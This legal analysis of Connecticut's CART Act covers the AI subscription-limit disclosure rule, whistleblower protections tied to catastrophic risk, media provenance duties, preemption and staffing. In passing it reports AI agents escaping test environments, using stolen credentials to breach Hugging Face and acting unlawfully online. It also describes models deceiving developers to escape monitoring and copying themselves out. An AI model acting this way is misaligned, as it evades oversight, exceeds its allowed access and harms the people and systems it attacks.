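Since 1 October 2026, large AI companies have had to explain the limits of their paid plans, avoid policies that punish whistleblowers, and mark the images, audio and video that their systems produce. Tong's September notice left out these three sets of duties. The companies had much less time to prepare than employers, who have until October 2027 to get ready for the hiring rules.

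### The subscription rule

The subscription rule now in force comes from House Bill 5222, a consumer protection bill that also deals with cannabis and fire inspections. It replaced section 1 of the CART Act, which covered anyone who sold an AI product by subscription, however small the business. Legislators voted to repeal that section and adopt the narrower rule within days of passing the act. Governor Lamont signed the bill on 2 June 2026 as Public Act 26-100, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026), which may be another reason some accounts date the CART Act to 2 June. The repeal took effect immediately, so section 1 never applied to anyone.

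According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), the replacement applies only to companies that create or produce a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users and offer it to the public for personal use. Those users apparently don't have to be in Connecticut. Small sellers are exempt, so the gap in Tong's notice didn't harm them.

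Some law firms' summaries could still mislead readers. Davis Polk (2026) says this appears to be the first state law aimed at AI subscriptions, but its note describes the original section 1, which was replaced. Wiggin and Dana lists the original section and its replacement as if both applied.

A company that sold only a text chatbot could also argue that the rule doesn't cover it, because the new definition describes generative AI as technology that uses machine learning to generate "images, audio or video". Tong's office could reply that the definition also includes systems that use natural language processing, and that the rule specifically mentions limits on tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure usage. Legislators probably wouldn't have mentioned tokens if they wanted to leave out chatbots. The point may not matter for the largest services, because many of them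 generate images as well as text.

A covered company must give the customer written notice of the key terms and get written acceptance before it starts a subscription or takes any money. The notice must contain enough information for a reasonable consumer to decide whether to buy. That includes any limits on the quantity or quality of the service, such as a cap on images or transcription, and any limits the company may impose based on the customer's behavior. The company must also disclose whether it has discretion to restrict access or make the service worse.

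The new rule also covers limits on quality, which are less obvious. At busy times, a company might send some subscribers' questions to a cheaper and weaker model, and most of them would never know that their answers were worse. The company can do this under the rule, but it has to tell subscribers beforehand that it may.

The company could try to do so in one sentence, such as "We may change any feature at any time." That discloses the company's discretion but not how much service the customer gets for $20 a month, and Tong could argue that no reasonable consumer could decide on that basis. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI's Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026), an article in the payments trade press, notes that providers can change these limits quickly as they release models or adjust computing capacity. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague, and the rule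 will accomplish little if a vague notice satisfies it.

The rule protects Connecticut residents, but not when they act in a commercial or employment context. A freelance illustrator who buys an image plan for work is probably not a consumer under this rule, but someone who buys the same plan to make birthday cards is. Companies usually can't tell these buyers apart at checkout, so most will presumably send the notice to both.

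### When a company cuts a limit before renewal

Suppose a company with five million users sells a plan for $20 a month that allows 100 images a day. A Bridgeport resident subscribes on 15 October 2026, after receiving and accepting a proper notice. In December the company decides to cut the limit to 40 images a day from her next renewal, on 15 December. It tells nobody and charges her card as usual.

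At renewal, the notice needs to cover only limits and discretion that are new or have changed. A cut from 100 images to 40 is a change, so the company had to tell her in writing and get her written acceptance before it renewed the plan or took her $20. A box for her to tick would probably have been enough, but an email saying that she accepted the change by continuing to use the service probably wouldn't, because the acceptance has to come from her.

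To win, Tong's office would have to prove that the company's system was large enough and open to the public, that the teacher was a Connecticut resident buying for herself, that the limit had changed, and that the company renewed the plan or charged her without giving the notice or getting her acceptance. It wouldn't have to show that 40 images a day was a bad deal, or even that she noticed. Most of the evidence would be in the company's billing records, which would also show how it had treated every other subscriber in the state. A civil penalty would require proof that the violation was wilful, as in other CUTPA cases.

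The case would be harder if the company had made the cut on 1 December, in the middle of her term. The rule doesn't forbid that if the first notice disclosed that the company could do it. When the plan renewed two weeks later, the company could argue that it owed no new notice because the limit was 40 images a day both before and after the renewal. Tong would reply that the limit at renewal should be compared with the one she accepted in October. Otherwise a company could avoid the renewal notice by making every cut the day before renewal. Tong's reading is better, though the rule's wording gives the company an argument.

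People who subscribed before October 2026 and keep the same plan may never receive a full statement of its limits under the rule. They received no initial notice, and at renewal the company has to describe only what is new or changed.

It is also unclear what a company must do when a subscription renews and nothing has changed. Read literally, the rule forbids any renewal without a notice and a written acceptance, which for a monthly plan would mean 12 acceptances a year. The headline of Subscription Insider's *Connecticut Requires Written Acceptance for Certain AI Subscription Renewals* (2026) suggests that only some renewals need written acceptance. That narrower reading would be more sensible, since customers who have to click "accept" every month will soon stop reading the notices, but it would help if Tong's office said which reading it will apply.

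In June 2026, Karl Kahn of Washington, D.C., filed a class action against Anthropic alleging that the usage limits on two of its Claude Max plans were difficult to understand, according to PYMNTS's *Connecticut Requires AI Companies to Disclose Subscription Limits*. A Connecticut subscriber with the same complaint could not sue under the new rule, but could still try suing under CUTPA's general ban on deceptive practices.

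### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Section 2 of the CART Act, on whistleblowers, deals with much larger dangers. It applies to frontier developers that do business in Connecticut, and most of it depends on the term "catastrophic risk".

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model either giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

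An AI agent that broke into hospital networks on its own and caused $2 billion in damage would meet this definition. Sixty suicides that families blamed on a chatbot over a year would not, because they were separate incidents. A collapse in share prices wouldn't count either, since the act excludes equity from the property it covers. The act also makes exceptions for information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, for lawful federal government activity, and for combinations of a model with other software if the model didn't materially increase the risk.

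### Who can report, and to whom

A frontier developer cannot legally have a policy or contract that lets it punish any employee for actions that Connecticut's general whistleblower law already protects, such as reporting suspected illegal conduct to the authorities.

The act goes further for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address certain dangers. These include catastrophic risks and real harm caused by the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or by loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A covered employee can report company activity that breaks no law if she has reasonable cause to believe that it poses "a specific and substantial danger to the public health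 or safety" because of a catastrophic risk.

The distinction between the two groups could leave some knowledgeable people unprotected. An engineer who maintains the company's servers might see a model copying itself to an outside computer, but monitoring models isn't her job. Section 2 might not protect her unless she suspected something illegal and reported it to the authorities.

The act has a second gap, which Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* (2026) doesn't mention. The note says that developers may not retaliate against covered employees, but the act's prohibition is narrower. A developer may not "make, adopt, enforce or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that provides for retaliation. A confidentiality agreement that allowed the company to fire a safety researcher for reporting a catastrophic risk would clearly violate the act. But if a manager fired her a week after she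 reported one, at a company whose handbook forbids retaliation, Tong would probably have to prove that the company had an unwritten policy of punishing whistleblowers. The researcher might have a claim under the general whistleblower law or her contract, but section 2 doesn't create one. California's law does let employees sue, according to Davis Polk.

By 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must also have a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report such dangers anonymously. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the last full calendar year. The company must keep the employee informed about its investigation and what it has done, so it will need a way to reply without knowing who the employee is.

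An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone whose alarm is honest but unreasonable can report anonymously, but would lack that protection if her manager identified her. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except those accused in a report.

None of these reports has to go to Tong. California and New York also require large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk, but Connecticut does not, so his office can't check an employee's account against a plan required by Connecticut law. He will probably learn of a violation only if an employee tells him or somebody shows him a contract.

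Section 2 doesn't explicitly require the employee to work in Connecticut. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, and one might argue that Connecticut has no authority to regulate its contract with a researcher in San Francisco. That researcher would already have similar protection, since Davis Polk finds that Connecticut's provisions largely mirror California's. For her, the main benefit of the act may be that a second attorney general can sue her employer.

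### Small penalties and quick injunctions

A violation of section 2 carries a civil penalty of up to $1,000, and Tong doesn't have to prove that it was wilful. If a developer never gave its 200 covered employees the notice of their rights that the act has required since October, and each employee counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000. That is 0.04% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a developer counts as large, and some developers have many times that revenue.

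If the whole failure counted as one violation, the maximum would be $1,000. Section 2 doesn't specify how a court should count violations. The count may depend on which of the act's two methods the company chose for informing its staff. One is to send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and get an acknowledgment from each. Counting by employee seems natural there. The other is to post a notice in each workplace and send an equivalent to new and remote staff. Under that method, a missing poster in one office looks more like a single violation, even if 200 people work there.

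No developer of this size would change its conduct to save $200,000, but an injunction could force it to. Tong can ask the Superior Court in Hartford to order a company to stop enforcing a contract, send the missing notices or set up the anonymous channel. A company that loses would normally ask for a stay, which suspends the order until the appeal is over, but Section 2 doesn't allow one. If an appeal took 18 months, the company would have to obey the order throughout, and a researcher who had stayed quiet because of her contract could speak long before the case ended. Davis Polk also regards the ban on stays as significant.

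If the state wins, it can also recover the costs of its investigation, expert witnesses and lawyers. In a case about the inner workings of an AI company, those costs could easily exceed the penalty. Being able to recover them removes one reason for Tong not to sue, though it does little more to deter the company.

### Marked images, audio and video

Section 15 requires large providers to add provenance data to the media their systems create or materially alter. This data records a file's origin and changes, and is stored in the file or its metadata. The data must let a consumer assess whether the provider's system made or altered the content. Providers must also use reasonable methods to make the data hard to remove. One method the act names is a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group.

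As with the subscription rule, the marking duty applies only to systems that have more than a million users a month and are open to the public for personal use, and only the attorney general can enforce it. It doesn't cover text, so an essay written by a chatbot needs no mark. Cropping a photo or adjusting its brightness doesn't count as materially altering it, but replacing a person's face surely would.

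A provider doesn't have to put a visible label on the picture. Someone who sees a fake photograph of a flood in Hartford would need software to read the data, and the act doesn't clearly require the provider to supply it. Davis Polk says California requires providers to offer a free detection tool.

The data may also disappear before anyone looks for it. A screenshot of a marked image is a new file and usually won't carry the original's metadata. Section 15 doesn't require social media platforms to preserve the data or prohibit people from removing it. California and Utah, by contrast, place duties on large platforms and on makers of devices such as cameras. Connecticut may follow them, because the act requires its working group to propose legislation that would make platforms signal when they show synthetic content.

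Even so, this may be the easiest of the three sets of duties for Tong's office to check. Without a complaint or a subpoena, an investigator could make 20 pictures with each popular image generator, check which files lack provenance data, and try simple ways of removing it from the rest.

Proving a violation would take longer, because the provider has to add the data only "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable". A provider that added nothing would struggle to explain why when its competitors had added the data. One whose marks disappeared after a screenshot would have a better defense, since there may be no available method that survives everything users do to a picture. The rule also doesn't apply when one business licenses a generator to another. If a popular photo app uses a licensed model, the model's developer could rely on that exception, and the app's owner could argue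 it didn't produce the system.

### What the office's silence shows

Tong doesn't appear to have made any public statement about these three sets of duties between the September notice and early December 2026.

The notice's focus on privacy doesn't explain the omissions, since it also covers chatbots that act romantically toward children. The repeal of section 1 took the subscription rule out of the CART Act, but that probably doesn't explain why the notice omits the rule. Public Act 26-100 also replaced the rules on surveillance pricing and facial recognition in Senate Bill 4, and the Connecticut Attorney General still listed both under that bill. The office seems to have worked from the two bills as legislators first passed them, which would have included section 1.

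Tong does care about subscriptions. He has warned companies that he will enforce the state's general rules on canceling them, according to Subscription Insider's *Connecticut AG Warns Businesses It Will Enforce Subscription Cancellation Rules*. His silence on whistleblowers is stranger, because he charged in the same notice that the industry's conduct was potentially catastrophic.

Companies can't use the silence as a defense, and it doesn't rule out an investigation. The more likely problem is that people who could report violations won't know to do so. This hardly matters for marked media, which the office can test itself, and a subscriber may well complain about a smaller limit without knowing which law applies. It matters more for whistleblowers, because Tong may have no other way to find out what happened at an AI developer.

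New York's attorney general took a more direct approach that same week. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reported that her office asked people at AI companies to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints. Tong's notice did not mention that he had any power over AI developers' policies.

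## Federal opposition, court challenges and the office's staff

Tong wants Congress to regulate AI companies without stopping Connecticut from regulating them too. He and 25 other attorneys general took both positions in a letter dated 23 September 2026 to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate. New York's Letitia James led the group, which covered 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa and included a Republican, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma.

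The letter followed several incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, left the closed environments where companies were testing them. In July, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their agents had reached the open internet and acted unlawfully there, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). The attorneys general blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for achieving goals. They doubted that the companies' incentives would lead them to fix the problem quickly on their own.

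They asked Congress for:

- federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts and backed by consistent benchmarks
- government-led investigations of AI incidents, with public findings
- safety leaders who can make decisions without pressure to maximize profit
- international cooperation to pace AI development and prevent harmful superintelligence
- safeguards against anticompetitive behavior
- no preemption of state laws, and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules

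Tong called President Trump "worse than useless" and said Congress "needs to wake up", according to Connecticut Daily Intel.

The attorneys general wrote that they were "working to hold frontier AI labs accountable under existing state laws", according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026). Tong had already said that Connecticut would join a multistate investigation into OpenAI, according to Connecticut Public's *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents* (2026).

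### Why ask for federal rules and defend state ones?

The two requests are compatible if federal law sets a minimum and lets states go further. For example, Congress could require expert testing of the most advanced models while Connecticut required companion apps to have a suicide protocol, and a company could obey both. State attorneys general can already sue under the federal law on children's online privacy, which is a precedent for letting states enforce a federal rule.

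The subjects also differ. Connecticut is poorly placed to test whether a model in California can escape its developer's control, and the CART Act hardly addresses that danger apart from its whistleblower rules. A state can more easily check whether an employer sent a notice or an app's operator posted a protocol.

The political difficulty is that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have called for national standards in place of 50 sets of state rules, according to The Star's *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* (2025). A bill that gave Tong the federal oversight he wants would probably also prompt demands that it preempt state law, and he would then have to decide how much of the CART Act he was willing to lose.

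So far he has opposed any such trade. In November 2025, he joined a bipartisan coalition, led by the attorneys general of New York, North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire, that sent Congress a letter asking it not to ban state AI laws. The National Association of Attorneys General says in its summary of the letter (NAAG (2025)) that the coalition wanted federal and state governments to work together instead. Tong called the proposed ban "a handout to Big Tech," as quoted in Inside Investigator's *Tong, 36 Other AGs Defend States’ Right to Regulate AI*.

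### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Congress has been reluctant to ban state AI regulation. In 2025, the Senate rejected a ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1 (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). Supporters tried to add a ban to the annual defense bill that autumn, but the bill passed without it. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that relies on his existing powers.

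The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and make states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. The order also called on the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look at standards or policies that might override state law, and on White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

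The administration's main argument is that a patchwork of state rules makes compliance expensive, especially for startups. The argument has some merit, because an employer that hires in both Connecticut and Colorado will have to give applicants different information at different times, and neither state's notice will meet the other's requirements. Rob Sampson, a Republican state senator, made a similar argument against the CART Act in Connecticut Senate Republicans' *Sen. Sampson Questions Wisdom of S.B. 5 as Bureaucratic Overreach* (2026), saying that AI is a national issue and that state mandates raise costs for consumers.

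Trump has also argued that China will catch up if American companies must follow 50 sets of rules. That objection seems weaker against this act, which doesn't restrict the models a company can train or how much computing power it can use. Requiring a notice to job applicants or a label in a chat window is unlikely to determine whether China catches up.

Many states have kept legislating anyway, as Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June. That month, state lawmakers wrote to Congress opposing the proposed Great American AI Act because it would preempt state laws. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the proposal would also authorize $100 million a year for a federal center on AI standards. The proposal was still a discussion draft on 18 November,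 so Congress would have to act unusually fast to displace Connecticut's chatbot rules before they take effect on 1 January.

Some Republican officials also want states to act against AI companies. In August 2026, 15 Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach and stop certain high-risk cybersecurity tests. A federal ban on state enforcement would limit those attorneys general as well as Tong.

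It is unclear whether the Justice Department or an industry group has challenged the CART Act. StateScoop's article on the dispute between the federal government and the states mentions no such case, but it is mostly about New York, so the omission is weak evidence. December would be a natural time to sue over the chatbot rules, because trade groups often challenge a state law in the weeks before it takes effect, hoping a judge will suspend it before companies have to comply.

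### What could displace the act

StateScoop overstates the effect of Trump's executive order by describing it as "banning states from enforcing their laws regulating artificial intelligence". The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state law, but an executive order is not a statute. It directs federal officials in using their existing powers, which don't include repealing a Connecticut law. If Tong sued a companion app company in February 2027 and its only defense was the order, that defense should fail.

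Congress could displace the CART Act by passing a law that expressly forbids states to regulate AI. A federal law without such a clause could also displace it if a company could not obey both laws or if the state law obstructed Congress's goals. A federal agency's regulation can have the same effect, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. A Federal Trade Commission policy statement would not normally be enough, because it explains how the agency reads existing law and doesn't make new law.

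The Justice Department can't cancel a state statute either. Its task force would have to persuade a judge that the statute is invalid, and the president's disapproval isn't a legal ground for that. The funding conditions leave the act in force but would cost Connecticut federal grants for keeping it, so their success would depend on whether the state's legislators valued the grants more than the act. The state could argue in court that Congress, which controls federal spending, never authorized those conditions.

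How much authority Tong would lose through preemption would depend on the federal law's wording. A law against state rules that single out AI would probably preempt sections 5 and 6 of the CART Act, even though they are enforced through CUTPA, because the duties they impose are specific to AI. But the same law might leave in place CUTPA's general ban on deception and the civil rights laws. Tong would then have roughly the powers he had before 2027, and could still sue a company that falsely advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers.

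The law's protections for children may be the safest from federal opposition. Trump's order calls for a preemption bill that would leave otherwise lawful state child safety laws in place. The CART Act protections in Tong's September notice are mostly about chatbots and children, so such a bill might spare most of them. But the exception doesn't bind the Justice Department's task force, and Congress could ignore it.

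### Free speech

Even without a new federal law, a company that Tong sued could argue that the act violates the Constitution. A First Amendment challenge is probably the most serious threat to the chatbot rules. Section 6 requires operators to have measures against excessive praise of a minor, and an investigator would have to read what a chatbot wrote to tell whether it praised a child excessively. Judges are usually hostile to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state generally has to show that it has a compelling reason for such a law and that a less restrictive one wouldn't work.

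An operator could also argue that the rule is too vague to follow. It could ask whether a chatbot's praise is excessive if it calls a poem shared by a 13-year-old brilliant, or if it does so every day for a month.

Tong's office could reply that section 6 regulates the design of a product that keeps children online, and that protecting them is a compelling reason to do so. It could also argue that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech, because no person chose the words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat chatbot output as protected speech at that early stage of the case. The parties later settled, so the decision is a fairly weak precedent. A company could answer that its employees shape the chatbot's replies and that users have a right to receive them.

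The closest recent ruling on a state law may be *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a September 2025 decision on California's limits on personalized social media feeds for minors. A federal appeals court let most of the law stand because NetChoice, an industry group, hadn't shown that the limits were unconstitutional in enough of the situations they covered. But the court blocked a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, which it considered a content-based restriction. Connecticut is in a different federal circuit, so federal judges there don't have to follow the decision.

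On that reasoning, Connecticut's own limits on feeds for minors have a decent chance of surviving a court challenge. The parental tools for managing screen time should also be fairly safe, since they don't depend on what the chatbot says. The rules on praise and feigned loneliness are much more vulnerable.

Disclosure rules are easier to defend because courts usually let a state require businesses to tell customers plain, uncontroversial facts about their products, as long as the burden is reasonable. The statement "You are talking to an AI" fits that description, and so does a notice naming the software that will rank a job application.

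### Section 230

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory comment on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but normally not Facebook. The statute also overrides state laws inconsistent with it.

A chatbot company would have trouble using this defense because its own system writes the replies, and the state would argue that nobody else provided the words. The state's argument is a little harder to make against Character.AI, where users write the character descriptions, but the company's model still composes what each character says. The defense might work better for an operator whose chatbot only quoted a passage from someone's website.

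The Section 230 defense is much stronger for social media. In August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 overrode a state law requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. Users provided the videos, and the law would have penalized platforms for carrying them.

Connecticut's new law on synthetic intimate images lets Tong seek penalties from a platform that leaves a user's image up after the 48-hour deadline, which makes it more vulnerable to that ruling than the CART Act. The limits on feeds for minors are less vulnerable than the images law but more vulnerable than the CART Act. Platforms would argue that choosing which posts to show is what publishers do, while Tong would argue that the state is regulating the platform's own design, regardless of what the posts contain.

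Tong faced a similar argument in the states' case against Meta. In October 2024, the judge held that Section 230 barred some of the states' claims about the design of Instagram and Facebook, but she let the deception claims continue. Tong therefore has good reason to include a deception claim whenever a company has advertised its product as safe.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden that commerce too heavily. A developer could argue that running one chatbot for Connecticut and another for everyone else is impractical, so the state is effectively regulating the whole country. In his order, Trump makes a similar complaint and lists interstate commerce among the grounds on which the task force should sue.

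The state replies that the chatbot rules treat a company in Stamford and one in San Francisco alike and apply only when somebody in Connecticut uses the product. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it has large effects elsewhere. Software companies can also adjust their products by location more easily than farmers can rebuild barns, which should help Connecticut.

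The objection would be more serious if Tong tried to use the whistleblower rules against a contract between a California company and an employee who had never worked in Connecticut. He could avoid the problem by choosing a case where the employee lives in Connecticut.

A company that won on any of these points wouldn't necessarily invalidate the whole act. Under section 1-3 of the general statutes, one invalid provision doesn't normally affect the others, so a judge could strike down the rule on excessive praise and leave the suicide protocol in force. But even a narrow challenge would take time, and the attorney general's office has to defend state laws as well as enforce them.

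### The staff the office was expected to need

The Connecticut General Assembly's budget analysts estimated the cost of that work in a fiscal note on the version of Senate Bill 5 that became law. They concluded that the attorney general's office would need seven more employees: three lawyers, two information technology analysts, a program manager and a paralegal.

The note puts the office's cost at $483,556 for the fiscal year ending in June 2027, which covers nine months of work, and $628,075 for the following year. Benefits, which the state pays from a different account, bring the totals to about $677,000 and $887,000. The benefit figures imply an average salary of around $88,000. That may be enough for a paralegal or a junior lawyer, but someone who can examine how a large model works could earn several times as much at an AI company.

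A fiscal note is an estimate and doesn't give the office any money. It is unclear whether legislators funded the seven jobs or whether Tong has filled them. The Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 17 April 2026, four days before the Senate replaced its text, so the committee's vote isn't evidence that it agreed to these jobs.

The office's work has also changed a little since the analysts wrote the note. They assumed that the office would enforce the original subscription rule, but the narrower rule that replaced it covers far fewer companies. They didn't count the limits on social media feeds as work for Tong's office. They expected the Department of Consumer Protection to enforce those limits and to hire more staff if there were enough violations.

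Whether seven people are enough depends on what Tong asks them to do. Two analysts could test the popular image generators in a few weeks, and a paralegal could check which companion apps have posted a suicide protocol. Three lawyers could send a fair number of warning letters and negotiate settlements like the one with TicketNetwork. A contested case against a large developer would be harder, because the company could hire more lawyers for that case than the state had to enforce the entire act.

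Because the start dates are staged, a team hired in October 2026 would have had three months to prepare for the chatbot rules and a year before the first hiring notices were due. Tong can also share the cost of a big case with other states, as he did in the case against Meta, though he then has less control over which claims come first.

Successful cases won't automatically pay for more staff. The Connecticut General Assembly's analysts expected penalties to go into the state's General Fund, which legislators can spend on anything. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 for a wilful CUTPA violation, the state would have to collect penalties for about 177 violations a year to cover the full cost of the seven jobs.

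Section 35 of the act offers one other source of expertise by requiring the office to work with a nonprofit organization on a technology fellowship pilot program. The program could bring in people who understand how AI systems work. It may cost money if the nonprofit wants payment, but the fiscal note includes no figure for it.

The new employees would join an office with plenty of other work. Between 24 September and 14 October 2026, Tong announced lawsuits against the Trump administration over fuel economy and power plant pollution, a settlement over illegal cannabis, and a move to revoke a former state official's pension. He was also leading a coalition of 45 states and territories in a case about generic drug prices. Lawyers who specialize in other subjects might not be available for AI cases anyway, but the office's leaders have to divide their attention among all the cases.

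### New York's AI unit

New York has organized the work more visibly. In *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026), the state's attorney general describes her office's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. The unit belongs to the Economic Justice Division, will work closely with the existing Bureau of Internet and Technology, and will share its expertise with the rest of the office.

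James announced the unit on 17 November 2026 and chose Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel for the division, to head it. According to StateScoop, the unit will lead enforcement of New York's RAISE Act, which from 1 January 2027 requires developers of certain advanced models to publish their safety practices and promptly report serious concerns. It will also help enforce the state's laws on chatbots and intimate images, and develop new policy proposals.

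Neither James nor StateScoop gives the unit's budget or number of staff, so the unit isn't necessarily larger than the team the analysts proposed for Connecticut. Its main advantage may be that one named person is responsible for it. An AI company employee in New York who wants to report something, or a company with a question about the rules, has an obvious place to go. Connecticut also has no equivalent of New York's rule on reporting safety incidents to the state.

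Connecticut doesn't seem to have created an AI unit like New York's, at least by mid-October. The attorney general's announcements in the three weeks around the act's first start date include a request for a review of how utilities use AI, but no AI unit. Tong could have created one since, or assigned the work to existing staff without announcing it. If he fills the seven jobs, he will have something close to New York's unit. If he doesn't, the lawyers who already handle privacy cases and data breach notices will probably have to enforce the chatbot rules too.
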